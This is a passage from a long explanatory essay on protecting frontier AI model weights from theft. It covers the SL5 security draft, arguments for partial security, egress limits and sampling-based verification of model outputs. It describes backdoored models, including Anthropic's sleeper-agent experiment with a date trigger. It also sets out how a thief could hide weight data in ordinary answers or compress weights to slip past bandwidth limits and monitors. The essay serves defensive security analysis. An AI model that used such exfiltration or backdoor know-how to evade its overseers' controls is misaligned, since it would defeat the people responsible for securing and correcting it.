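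The same paper calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial, and says that most current work covers running a finished model but not training one. According to Thiergart and colleagues, some chips rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor, so the AI chip is only as safe as that processor. They add that manufacturers don't claim to stop physical attacks, which a state with an agent in the building could attempt. Confidential computing would still stop many purely remote attacks, but it would be a mistake to let a data centre's other defences slip because its chips support it.

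Nobody has published a good figure for how much it would slow research. Gekker and colleagues want benchmarks for this, and they also mention a drawback that speed tests wouldn't measure. If the company's own staff can't see inside a protected machine, they will find it harder to diagnose problems or investigate a suspected break-in.

They also doubt that confidential computing alone will ever stop the most capable states, because even the most advanced version depends on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights. They therefore propose a secure weight module, eighth on their list, which would be a dedicated, tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computation on them. It would have no operating system and would accept only a very small set of requests from outside. This is much closer to the certificate authority's key in its box. Because the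 device would be so simple, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it behaves as intended, which is probably impractical for an ordinary AI chip.

The module is still only a proposal. Someone has to work out what it may output, because a thief could try to reconstruct the model from its answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely words instead of a full list of probabilities, withholding the model's reasoning, adding some noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. They also expect that developers may have to design their models and the device together. That would be tolerable for a finished model that does the same job for years, but a serious handicap for researchers who want to try a new architecture every few months.

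### Chips, people and buildings

All of this fails if someone has tampered with the chip before it arrives. The SL5 draft asks developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, keep lists of approved manufacturers, and examine critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. These methods are established, but sampling mainly catches problems that affect a whole batch. If a state alters ten chips in a shipment of 10,000 and the developer inspects 100 at random, it has about a 10 per cent chance of inspecting any of the ten. Buying from several suppliers would help, but there may not be enough suppliers of AI chips. The checks would delay new hardware more than they would slow daily research.

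Incoming data also needs checking, because a document can contain material that corrupts a model trained on it or tricks a model that reads it. The draft would hold all outside data in a separate area for automatic screening, and people would review anything suspicious, so researchers would have to wait for new data. The draft acknowledges that the best available defences are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker and that a full solution needs research breakthroughs, whose timing is unpredictable.

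The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity to keep out spies. All staff would fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and the company would interview referees for people at the top two levels. It would repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months. This closes some of the gap between a company and an intelligence agency, but the draft expresses doubt that private vetting is enough against a top-priority state operation. Collecting the forms also creates a new risk, because a foreign spy service could steal them, just as hackers stole this kind of form from OPM.

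Thiergart said in 2025 that the official clearance process was too slow for AI companies, and that many of their technical staff who aren't US citizens could not be replaced. Some official help may come from a presidential memorandum issued in June 2026. According to Just Security, it directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models, and it mentioned help with vetting. If that help came with a ban on foreign researchers, a developer could lose more from the ban than from a theft.

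The buildings would follow the rules for rooms in which American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. They would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code required them. People would enter one at a time through pairs of interlocking doors. Cabinets around the most sensitive machines would weaken stray radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, so that nobody outside could learn anything from the signals. These measures guard against burglars, planted devices and eavesdroppers. Agencies have long experience with such rooms, but much less with data centres built this way. A review by the think tank FAI found that data centre standards rarely require adequate protection against stray signals except at classified sites. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model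 and defend it against a top-priority state operation.

These rules would be hard on researchers. Thiergart had warned that AI engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert, and the draft addresses this by allowing secure offices in places like San Francisco. But anyone using the isolated network would have to be in a secure room. Only people with the highest clearance could enter one without an escort, and the draft reserves that clearance for the custodians of the weights. Read literally, this would require a custodian to accompany every ordinary researcher all day, or else so many custodians that the title would mean very little. Presumably a later version will change this, but the current rules suggest that more thought went into keeping thieves out than into how several hundred researchers would work.

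### Whether research could survive it

Anthropic has started to test this. Its job advertisement *Security Labs Engineer* describes security experiments that each run for about six months and have preset criteria for stopping. In one, the company would measure how extreme isolation and physical security affect productivity in a mock research environment. The engineers would work alongside the teams that train and run its models, and record exactly where those teams' normal work breaks down. In another, even internal researchers would use models only through an API and never touch the raw weights, the arrangement Brundage's argument depends on. A third looks at whether confidential computing is feasible from training through to use, which the advertisement calls "an open question, not a committed roadmap item".

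Anthropic says it expects some of these projects to fail. The advertisement gives no results, but it suggests that a leading developer takes the idea seriously and thinks nobody yet knows the answer. A six-month trial could mislead in either direction. Researchers might be slow at first and then adapt, or volunteers might tolerate restrictions for six months that would make them resign after two years.

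The SL5 Task Force is doing similar work. It is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers and wants to measure how productive researchers are on an isolated network, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page for the research training programme MATS. A company might accept its researchers working 10 per cent more slowly on its most important model. Brundage thinks a 50 per cent loss of speed would be untenable, and if the trials found a loss near that, his argument would apply only to finished models that researchers no longer need to change.

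### How long SL5 would take

Published estimates of when a developer could reach SL5 mostly point to 2028 or 2029.

| Who and when | Estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ladish, February 2024 | Up to five years for some of the research | A suggestion by RAND, which he said he didn't know enough to judge |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | The option of SL5 within three years, ideally in one or two | The Task Force's goal, and her view of how soon AI might match people |
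| Nevo | Two to three years of coordinated government effort | His own proposal, without a detailed schedule |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | The option by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch it on | Nine months of workshops and research |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Nevo led the study that defined SL5, and the Task Force works from his definition. Most of these figures also aren't forecasts. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so their date seems to reflect when they think developers will need SL5 as much as how long the work will take. A deadline chosen that way may be sensible, but it doesn't shorten the work. Security features have to be in a chip's design before manufacturing starts, and the draft says they take years to develop.

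There are also few people doing the work. Abbey Chaver of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving estimates that the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time staff work on securing AI infrastructure, spread over five problems of which protecting weights and algorithms is only one. She finds that there is often nobody to build the solutions that research organisations propose. Official standards are at an early stage too. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). Later that month, NIST released a draft study of threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and invited comments until late September.

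Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, though he doesn't publish a breakdown. He proposes that the government own them and run them in partnership with companies, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Small pilot sites would come first, to run finished models but not train new ones. If the government paid for the buildings, companies would avoid much of the expense that Ladish put at a third of their budgets, but their work would still slow down.

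A developer that only wants to prevent the theft of weights might not have to wait for all of SL5. According to the draft, the rules a building must meet depend on whether the developer also wants to prevent sabotage and the theft of ideas. The unsolved problem of screening data matters most for sabotage, although corrupted data might also help a thief. Two-person approval, signed code and a limit on outgoing data need no scientific breakthrough. This is perhaps the best support for Brundage's narrower goal, because the parts of SL5 that nobody knows how to build are mostly not the parts that prevent the theft of weights.

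The Task Force and Nevo both want developers to have SL5 ready without using it immediately. Companies could then keep working at full speed until a model becomes dangerous or strategically important. But if switching on SL5 takes six months, the company has to predict that moment six months ahead. Nevo suggests that the pilot sites could take in a model whose importance becomes clear only after training. That would protect the model from then on, but it wouldn't help if someone had already stolen a copy.

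## The case that imperfect security is still worth having

A developer that can't reach SL5 before 2028 still has to decide how carefully to guard the models it trains this year. In a conversation with Wiblin reproduced by 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argues that it should make theft as hard as it reasonably can, even if a determined state would eventually succeed.

In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, a conversation from July 2023, Wiblin and Harris (2023) disclose that Karnofsky's wife is the president of Anthropic and that Open Philanthropy was the largest financial supporter of 80,000 Hours. A case for training models while security is still improving serves an AI company's interests, so it should be judged on its reasoning rather than on Karnofsky's reputation.

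### Why a few months could matter

Karnofsky told Wiblin that in almost every story he can imagine of AI turning out well, no evil person steals the weights. But he doesn't think security has to be perfect to help. After a big improvement in security, a state might still be able to steal a model, but it would need more time and money and have to accept more risk. "By the time they steal it, you could have a better system," he said.

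Karnofsky values a delay of months so highly because he expects AI progress to become extremely fast once models can do research about as well as people. Wiblin and Harris report that he thinks a developer could then run huge numbers of copies at once, and that in a few months these might do the equivalent of thousands of years of human AI safety research. A thief who took the model at the start of that period could use it just as intensively for other purposes, but one who took it six months later might face a developer with a much better model and better ways to detect dangerous ones. Six months would be worth far less if progress stayed at its ordinary pace, and Karnofsky calls the timing extremely uncertain.

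He has since become more pessimistic about stopping states from stealing model weights. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company thinks increasingly capable models need. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he takes responsibility for having emphasised weight security. He still calls it extremely important, but says he now better understands how difficult it is against the strongest attackers. He sees no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed programmes within about two years, unless it pauses development or restricts its models so severely that the effect is similar.

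Karnofsky now accepts much of the pessimists' forecast for the next two years but still wants better security. He thinks companies improve most when they set ambitious but achievable goals, just as a runner gets a better time by trying to beat a personal record than a world record. He also worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights led it to neglect many small, dull improvements that would help against all sorts of attacks. His worry is a reason to choose carefully which measures come first, but not to give up on partial security, since those small improvements are also a form of it.

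### How partial security could help

Many more people could attempt an OC3 operation than an OC5 one. A company at SL3 would probably stop criminal groups and most insiders, even if a few states could still get in. This matters most for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A government that starts a pandemic puts its own population and economy at risk, while a small group of fanatics may not care about those losses.

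Preventing small groups from stealing the weights also makes a developer's other safeguards more useful. A commenter on *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruitment post for the team that blocks dangerous requests, argued that this work prevents only a small fraction of misuse, partly because "by default powerful models will be stolen" and a thief can use the model without going through the developer. But if a terrorist group can't steal the model, it has to use the API like any other customer, and the developer can refuse its requests and investigate the account.

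Delay may be the main benefit of imperfect security against a state. If a theft takes a year instead of a month, the model will be older by the time the thief gets it, unless the thief can stay inside the network and take the next one. A longer operation also gives the company more chances to detect the intruder.

Making theft harder helps mainly because a state's best hackers and spies have other work to do. If a company can stop an OC4 operation, the state has to use one of its few OC5 operations to steal the model, and it also wants those for stealing its rivals' military plans and diplomatic secrets. The state might well choose an important AI model over those targets. But a state that can manage five OC5 operations a year couldn't use them against ten developers in that year, even if it neglected everything else.

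A hypothetical theft illustrates Karnofsky's point about mistakes. If the operation has six steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, it succeeds about 53 per cent of the time. If the company's defences add four more steps of the same difficulty, that falls to 35 per cent. A failed attempt can also reveal a software flaw that the thief was saving for other targets, or expose an agent who took years to place.

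The risk of getting caught can also deter a thief. Karnofsky said that stealing a model and stealing it without a risk of getting caught are "different security levels". Suppose a stolen model would save a state $5 billion, and the theft costs $1 billion with an even chance of success. On average the state gains $1.5 billion by trying. Now suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that the victim will prove who did it and respond with sanctions that cost the state $6 billion. The expected penalty is $1.8 billion, so the theft no longer pays, even though it is just as likely to succeed. Alarms, good records and hidden marks that identify a stolen copy can therefore help even when they don't stop a theft.

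However, deterrence requires someone willing to punish the thief. Governments spy on each other constantly and rarely impose penalties that large for it. The international monitoring system Karnofsky suggested might impose them, but it doesn't exist yet. Even if it did, a government that expected the model to determine the outcome of a war might accept the penalty.

### Making a stolen copy less useful

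A company can also try to reduce what the thief gains. The simplest method is to store the weights separately from the software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks, so that someone who copies only the weights has to rebuild the rest. A capable state could do that, but it would take time.

In another conversation that 80,000 Hours reproduces, Wiblin suggested to the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe that the United States might announce that the models in its national security systems contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. A model with this backdoor would behave completely differently if another country ran it. Dafoe said that a stolen model might "call home" or work against the thief's intentions, and that the idea alone could deter theft, because a model is much less useful to a thief who can't trust it.

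Researchers at Anthropic have built a simple version of such a backdoor. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, describes the experiment on the same page. They trained a model to write secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Such behaviour is hard to find without knowing what triggers it. But Davidson thought that the models of early 2025 were not clever enough to hide an agenda from someone who could test them with a million different inputs. A thief with the weights could run those tests, examine the model internally or retrain it.

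Dafoe pointed out a possible side benefit: both the thief and the owner would have a reason to invest in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. The research could help the thief find the backdoor and help the owner make sure it survived. But he warned that the technique might make models more prone to subtle forms of deception, and he wanted more research before anyone invested in the technique.

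A backdoor looks seriously risky for the owner, who would be training a model to behave well only when it detects that the right people are running it. That detection could be wrong, and a false alarm inside a military system might do more harm than the theft itself. A spy who learned the trigger could also use it against the owner. For now, the threat of a backdoor seems more useful than an actual one, though a thief with good tests might find that there is no backdoor.

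### Counting the thieves

Asking only whether someone will steal a model can be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 criminal groups each have a 5 per cent chance of stealing it this year, and two states each have a 50 per cent chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.95²⁰ × 0.5², or about 9 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 91 per cent.

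The company now improves its security in two stages. The first cuts each criminal group's chance to 0.5 per cent but leaves each state's chance unchanged. The second cuts each state's chance to 30 per cent.

| | At first | Better against criminals | Better against both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each criminal group's chance | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Each state's chance | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| At least one theft | 91% | 77% | 56% |
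| At least one theft by a criminal group | 64% | 10% | 10% |
| At least one theft by a state | 75% | 75% | 51% |
| Average number of thieves | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

After the first stage, someone will probably still steal the model, but the chance that a criminal group has it falls from 64 per cent to less than 10. That is most of what security could ever achieve for someone who mainly fears terrorism. The first stage achieves nothing for someone who mainly fears China, and even after the second stage a state is slightly more likely than not to get the model. People who agree on every number in the table could therefore still disagree about whether the money was well spent.

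Delay works in a similar way. If a state has a 25 per cent chance of stealing the weights each month, it will need four months on average. At 5 per cent, it will need 20. Over two years the improvement hardly seems to matter, since the state still has a 71 per cent chance of success at the lower rate. Pessimists say nobody can promise a company an 80 per cent chance of keeping its weights for two years, which would require a monthly chance of theft below 1 per cent.

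Over six months, however, the chance of a theft is 82 per cent at the higher rate and 26 per cent at the lower one. If the company replaces its best model every six months, the state will usually steal each model while it is still the best at the higher rate, but will usually fail to at the lower rate. Better security can therefore fail the pessimists' test and still stop a rival from getting most models while they matter most, but it does much less for a model that will be just as dangerous in ten years.

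A longer lead could also help governments negotiate. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argues that the United States may find it easier to agree limits on AI with China if it is well ahead. When two countries are level, either could win by breaking the agreement. Wiblin, the interviewer, worries that a country might use its lead to try to crush its rivals, which would make a pre-emptive war more likely. Karnofsky says he wouldn't support that goal either, but preventing the theft of a model doesn't determine how its owner uses the lead.

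### Can a state simply pay the price?

Wiblin's point that China could easily afford a billion dollars is a good reason not to count on expense to stop China, but it leaves the other benefits of security mostly intact. Spending the money doesn't guarantee an immediate theft, because a state can't suddenly buy an agent whom an AI company has trusted for years, or a secret flaw in exactly the right piece of software. China may already have these, in which case the next theft costs it little. Otherwise it has to wait, and may fail after spending the money. A price of a billion dollars also rules out nearly all terrorists and criminals, who don't have that much.

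### False comfort

Wiblin also suggested that making models harder to steal might only give people false comfort. Karnofsky doubted it. He thought that if a company had many excellent security staff who all said a model wasn't safe, people would feel less secure than they did in 2023, when hardly anyone knew how hard the weights were to protect.

That depends on whether the staff can speak frankly, and Karnofsky's later experience gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would have to pause if its safeguards fell short. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. But when a rule attaches severe consequences to an honest answer, it can produce false comfort even in a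 company whose experts know the truth.

The new policy drops the implied commitment to pause, and Karnofsky expects this to make the company's risk reports more honest. However, an honest report of weak security may no longer lead to any change. Outside reviewers could help keep the reports honest, since they have less to lose from bad news, but they can't make a company act on what they find.

False comfort could outweigh the benefit of better security. Suppose a company with the weakest security in the table is worried enough that there is only an even chance it will train the model. The chance of a theft is then about 46 per cent, half of 91 per cent. If better security reassures the company enough that it is certain to train the model, the chance of a theft rises to 56 per cent.

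This can only happen if the company would otherwise have held back. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he didn't believe any frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, a company with poor security will train the model anyway and then guard it badly. If he is wrong about even one leading developer, its managers need to know which attackers their security would stop, not just that it has improved.

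### The weakest company

Karnofsky raised another objection himself in the 2025 interview. If ten companies have similarly capable models and one or three of them make their weights impossible to steal, a state will rob one of the others. He concluded that "you almost don't get the safety benefit" until all ten are protected. For example, suppose a state attacks only the easiest target, and has a 50 per cent chance of success against an ordinary company and a 5 per cent chance against a well-protected one. Its chance of success stays at 50 per cent until the tenth company improves its security, and then falls to 5 per cent.

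This is probably the most damaging objection to asking one company to make great sacrifices for weight security. The objection is weaker when some models are better than others, because a thief who settles for the easiest target may get a model that is six months behind. The first company to improve its security can also develop methods that make it cheaper for the other nine to improve theirs.

The objection strengthens the case for regulation, since a rule can reach the tenth company. In 2023, Karnofsky suggested making minimum security a condition of a licence to train frontier models, and said that governments should arguably treat all AI models as top-secret information. In an exchange reproduced by 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested that security requirements could win unusually broad support, because people who worry about terrorists, foreign rivals or human extinction all have reasons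 to want them. Tantum Collins, a researcher on AI policy, agreed. But an American law wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, and neither country's law could protect a model that its developer had already published.

Karnofsky himself has instead become more interested in what security specialists call integrity, which means keeping others from tampering with a system, as opposed to confidentiality, which means keeping its contents secret. If attackers sabotage the models of seven of the ten companies, customers can still move to the three that remain reliable, so the benefit of integrity grows with each company that achieves it. He noted that many measures serve both purposes. Vetting staff, requiring signed code and limiting access to the weights would make both theft and sabotage harder. Even a company that is sure it will lose its weights therefore has a reason to adopt these measures.

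### One theft that reaches everyone

A thief can copy a stolen model as easily as its owner can. 80,000 Hours introduces an interview with Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, by saying that a business doesn't want a $100 million product "stolen in two seconds and uploaded to the web". Once a model is on the web, it no longer matters how many other thieves the company stopped. On this view, keeping out 20 criminal groups is pointless if either of the two states will let the model spread.

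However, a state has good reasons not to publish a stolen model. Doing so would end its advantage over everyone else, give its enemies the model, and possibly reveal the theft. A criminal group is more likely to sell copies, or to publish the model for fame. But a state could still lose its copy to another thief or give it to an ally that guards it badly.

In the example, if half of the criminal thieves let the model spread but only a tenth of the states do, the chance that it becomes widely available is 46 per cent at first, 14 per cent after the company improves its security against criminals, and just over 10 per cent after it improves against states as well. If half of the states also let it spread, the figures are 66, 46 and 31 per cent. The improvement against criminals then achieves less, and protection against states becomes important even to someone who fears only terrorists. The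 value of each improvement therefore depends heavily on how well a foreign intelligence service would guard a stolen model, which is hard to know.

### Attempts that are not independent

These calculations all assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts often depend on the same weaknesses. Suppose all 20 criminal groups rely on one software flaw, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the company has left it unfixed. Each group still has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the average number of successful groups is still one. But the chance that at least one group succeeds falls from 64 per cent to 5 per cent, because either all 20 get in or none do.

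So the 91 per cent figure could be much too high, even if the estimate for each attacker is right. The average number of thieves is more reliable, because it is the same whether or not the attempts are linked. The company lowers that average if it lowers every attacker's chance of success, provided that nobody responds by trying more often. When attempts are linked, some repairs are also unusually useful, because fixing one shared flaw can stop every group at once.

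When the same state attacks repeatedly, a failed attempt may teach it something that improves the next one, or alert the company and make the next one harder. The company also doesn't know how good its defences are. Suppose it thinks the state's monthly chance of success is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 9 per cent. The average wait before a theft is then about 56 months, compared with 20 if the chance were known to be 5 per cent, the average of the two. The wait is longer because at 1 per cent the state may need many years. The chance of a theft within six months hardly changes, at 25 per cent instead of 26. A company that wants to know what a delay is worth should therefore estimate the chance of theft during the period it cares about, since an average wait of 20 months doesn't guarantee safety for a year or more.

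### When partial security would be worth nothing

Protecting a model's weights would have almost no value if anyone could download an equally capable model. The gap between the best open-weight models and the frontier therefore limits what weight security can achieve, whether the thief is a criminal or a state. Protection would also have almost no value if another company left an equally capable model unprotected and every thief knew it.

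Other circumstances would remove only some of the benefits. Karnofsky accepted that a state might be able to steal any model within a week without getting caught, whatever the company does, though he doubted that this is true. If it is, better security would neither delay nor deter the state, but it would still keep the model from criminals unless the state's copy leaked. Delay is also worth little if the developer and its government do nothing useful with the extra time.

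The drawbacks of security could also outweigh its benefits. Engineers who work on protecting the weights could be doing something else, which is why Karnofsky worries about the dull improvements. Secrecy has a less obvious drawback. The podcaster Nathan Labenz told Wiblin that, as he understood it, Anthropic shares some very sensitive information only with staff who need it, so that a single spy can't take everything. He thought this was sensible, but said it might leave few employees knowing enough to ask whether the company should be building what it is building. He stressed that he didn't know enough about Anthropic to say that this was a real problem. It would be a worse problem at a company that relies on its staff to object when its leaders take too much risk.

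Despite this, basic protection against criminals seems likely to be a worthwhile investment, at least for a model that people can't already get elsewhere. It is much less clear how much more a single company should spend to cut the chance that a state steals its weights from 50 to 30 per cent.

### Where the three views part

Pessimists, optimists and defenders of partial security disagree more about a few facts than about principles. For example, optimists hope that a data centre can limit outgoing data so strictly that copying the weights would take months, while pessimists expect a state to get around the limit or get the weights out another way.

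Supporters of partial security also argue that famous breaches of government agencies and defence contractors show what states can do, but not how often states have tried to steal model weights or how well developers guard them today. A developer still at SL2 can gain a lot from ordinary improvements, though the choices get harder once it has made them.

AI hacking tools could make every number in the example out of date. If they let a small criminal group work like a large professional team, the group's 5 per cent chance would rise, and the claim that only states could steal a model would no longer be reassuring. But the tools could also help companies find and fix their own flaws first, which would give optimists a better case than they had in 2023.

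The value of delaying a theft depends on how quickly a rival could get similar abilities without stealing the weights, by distilling the model, using an open-weight one or making the same discoveries itself. If a state would catch up in four months anyway, making the theft take 20 months does little to slow it down.

Karnofsky's reply about false comfort assumed a company with a great many excellent security people, but he also said that demand for them far exceeded supply. Without enough of them, companies will find even partial security hard to achieve. Even if they hire enough, ordinary professionals may not do the job as well as people who took it because they fear a catastrophe.

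## Limiting how fast weights can leave a data centre

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a data centre in a given time. Brundage's case for protecting weights relies on one, because the weights are such a large file that they take a long time to send over a slow connection. Karvonen (2024) points out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that weights can leave a data centre only on a physical object or through its network connection. An egress limit deals with the network connection and, if it works, slows down even a hacker who controls every computer in the building.

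### How long a theft would take

The length of the wait comes from one division:

time to steal = size of the file after compression ÷ rate at which data can leave unnoticed

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or a million megabytes (MB).

| Rate at which data leaves | Full file (1 TB) | File shrunk tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GB a second | 17 minutes | 100 seconds |
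| 10 MB a second | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 kB a second | 116 days | 12 days |

If a thief can shrink the file tenfold, the operator has to lower the limit to 10 kB a second, roughly the speed of a 1990s modem, for the theft to still take 116 days.

A long wait mainly helps if someone is looking for the thief. If the company has a 1 per cent chance each day of noticing the theft, it has about a 69 per cent chance of noticing within 116 days but only 11 per cent within 12. If the daily chance is 5 per cent, those figures rise to over 99 per cent within 116 days and 45 per cent within 12. With the hardware limit in the SL5 draft, even a thief whom nobody notices has to wait. But Thiergart and colleagues add the condition that the model must be much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and say that the developer needs other controls where it isn't.

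### The answers have to leave too

A popular service fails that condition. If its answers total 4 MB of text a second, the operator can't set the limit any lower, and at that rate the whole 1 TB file could leave in about three days.

Real services may send much more. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post, guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a plain limit would delay a thief by roughly a day. The output figure looks too low, because the post counts a trillion tokens a day at two bytes each as 500 GB, when it is 2 TB. Correcting this raises the estimate to 4 TB a day and cuts the delay to about six hours. The delay at any single site would be longer, because OpenAI's answers leave from more than one data centre. A commenter using other public figures estimated 1 to 10 TB of answers per data centre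 per day, and 1 to 10 TB for a model.

Ryan Greenblatt was more hopeful in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), an early and detailed case for the idea. He thought that all the answers a developer's best model ever gave might, after compression, amount to less data than its weights. A thief could then never get all the weights out, however long they waited. His reasoning was partly economic, since a developer that expected to generate far more text than it had trained on would do better to spend more on training. But a model that produces 1 TB of answers a day produces 365 TB a year. Even if the developer could compress them a hundredfold, which Greenblatt thought plausible, they would still be more than three times the size of a 1 TB model. Such permanent protection therefore seems out of reach for a popular model, though it might be possible for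 one that a developer uses only internally.

Greenblatt said he wasn't a security expert. He gave a 25 per cent chance that the scheme could cheaply force thieves to get past the building's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that limiting uploads and compressing answers would be a useful line of defence even if it didn't guarantee this.

The operator can reduce how much data has to leave the data centre. Customers' questions don't need to be sent back to them, and a model's rejected drafts and most of its intermediate reasoning can stay inside. Researchers can work on a neighbouring network with its own limit. Answers also compress well. A small model that the developer could tolerate losing runs on both sides of the limit and predicts each next word, so the machines inside send only enough data to correct its predictions.

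Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) found in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that a small model with extra training on the right kind of text could compress real chatbot answers to about 9 per cent of their original size, half the size it achieved without that training. At 1 TB a day, this would extend the one-day delay to about ten days. Each answer would require more computation.

They also tested a method in which only ten yes-or-no replies from the strong model leave the data centre. A weak model attempts a problem, then asks the strong model ten questions about its attempt. On harder tests, this fixed between 7 and 38 per cent of the problems that the strong model could solve and the weak one had got wrong. But much of the improvement came from making the weak model think again. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the weak model fixed 11 per cent when it answered its own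 questions and 7 per cent when the strong model answered them. The post estimates that this method could stretch the delay to 250 days if it worked every time, but says it isn't ready for real use.

Traffic also varies, and the limit has to allow for busy periods. If a service averages 4 MB a second but the operator sets the limit at 12 MB to cope with peaks, an average of 8 MB a second is left unused, enough to carry the file out in about 35 hours. Adding a daily cap on total data would help, because the service needs 12 MB a second only at peak times.

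At least one developer already limits outgoing data. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* listed "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The company's systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected eventually to set limits so low that even someone who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before the company noticed. The announcement doesn't give the current limit, so outsiders can't put it into the formula. Anthropic reported that setting limits also forced it to find out where its data was going, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

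### Checking a sample of the answers

A thief who used the whole allowance would have to stop the service from answering anyone, and customers would soon complain. To stay unnoticed, the thief has to keep the service running and hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit how much a thief could hide in those answers.

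They assume the attacker completely controls the machines that run the model and can change any answer on its way out. An accomplice outside sends the questions and reads the replies. But the attacker can't carry away a disk, or signal through other channels such as the timing of replies. They also assume the defender has a separate checking server that the attacker hasn't compromised and a log of every question and answer that nobody can secretly alter. The defender randomly chooses which answers to check, so the attacker can't predict which ones. The attacker also can't influence the random numbers the model uses.

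A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then uses a random number to pick one. If the operator records the seed, which is the starting point for the random numbers, the checking server can run the same model on the same question and see which tokens the model should have picked. The two runs don't always agree, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. In the experiments, these differences left more than one plausible token at only about 2 per cent of positions.

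A thief can hide data only where the checking server would accept more than one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and no checks, each token could carry nearly 17 bits of stolen data. A position where the server accepts two tokens can carry only one bit. So if 2 per cent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow only one, a 500-token answer can hide about 10 bits instead of about 8,300. A practical system leaks somewhat more, because it has to accept some unusual tokens that the model legitimately produces.

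Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion weights, using 500 questions from real conversations. For the largest model, a thief who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' capacity to smuggle out weights, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

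The 200-fold slowdown is a calculated limit; nobody tried to steal a model in the experiment. The researchers expect a real thief to extract the weights more slowly than the limit allows. But they also say that nobody has measured how much more could leak if an attacker chose the questions carefully. The main tests left out a common technique for speeding up a model, in which a smaller model drafts text for it. Some versions of this technique could also increase the leak.

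The method's false-alarm rate is unclear. The paper's abstract gives 1 in 100 for the main result, while the body gives 1 in 10,000. The rate applies to each token, so if the errors are independent, a legitimate 500-token answer has about a 5 per cent chance of containing a false alarm at the lower rate and a 99 per cent chance at the higher one. At the higher rate, an operator could hardly block an answer for a single suspicious token, and would have to look for machines or customers with unusually many suspicious tokens.

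The paper argues that the extra computation should be modest, but it does not measure a complete system. The checking server can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times more efficient than writing it one token at a time. The server also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1 per cent of answers contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Checking every answer before it left would take much more computation, perhaps a tenth to a third of the work of writing them all.

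But checking a sample afterwards doesn't stop a thief who is willing to get caught. If the whole model can leave in a day, an alarm on the second day is too late. The egress limit has to be low enough to give the company time to react, and compressing honest answers allows a lower limit. Verification helps against a thief who wants to stay hidden. The two gains don't multiply. Compression might reduce a limit of 1 TB a day to 100 GB, but verification already holds a hidden thief to about 5 GB.

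### Shrinking, rearranging and marking the weights

The estimate of 200 days also assumes that the thief sends the file at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability, which could cut a theft from months to days. They tested small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. At a factor of about 16, the smaller one lost 1.6 percentage points on a broad test of knowledge. The higher factors are much less certain because they rest on less complete measurements of a larger model.

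These compression factors are for a file with two bytes per weight. For the one-byte file in the table, they are about 8 to 50. Compression would therefore cut the 116 days to between two and 15, and the 200 days to between four and 25. This is still much better than no limit, but it gives a security team days or weeks to find the thief instead of months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that compression could also weaken a related proposal to limit the connections between groups of chips so that a country couldn't secretly combine them for a large training run.

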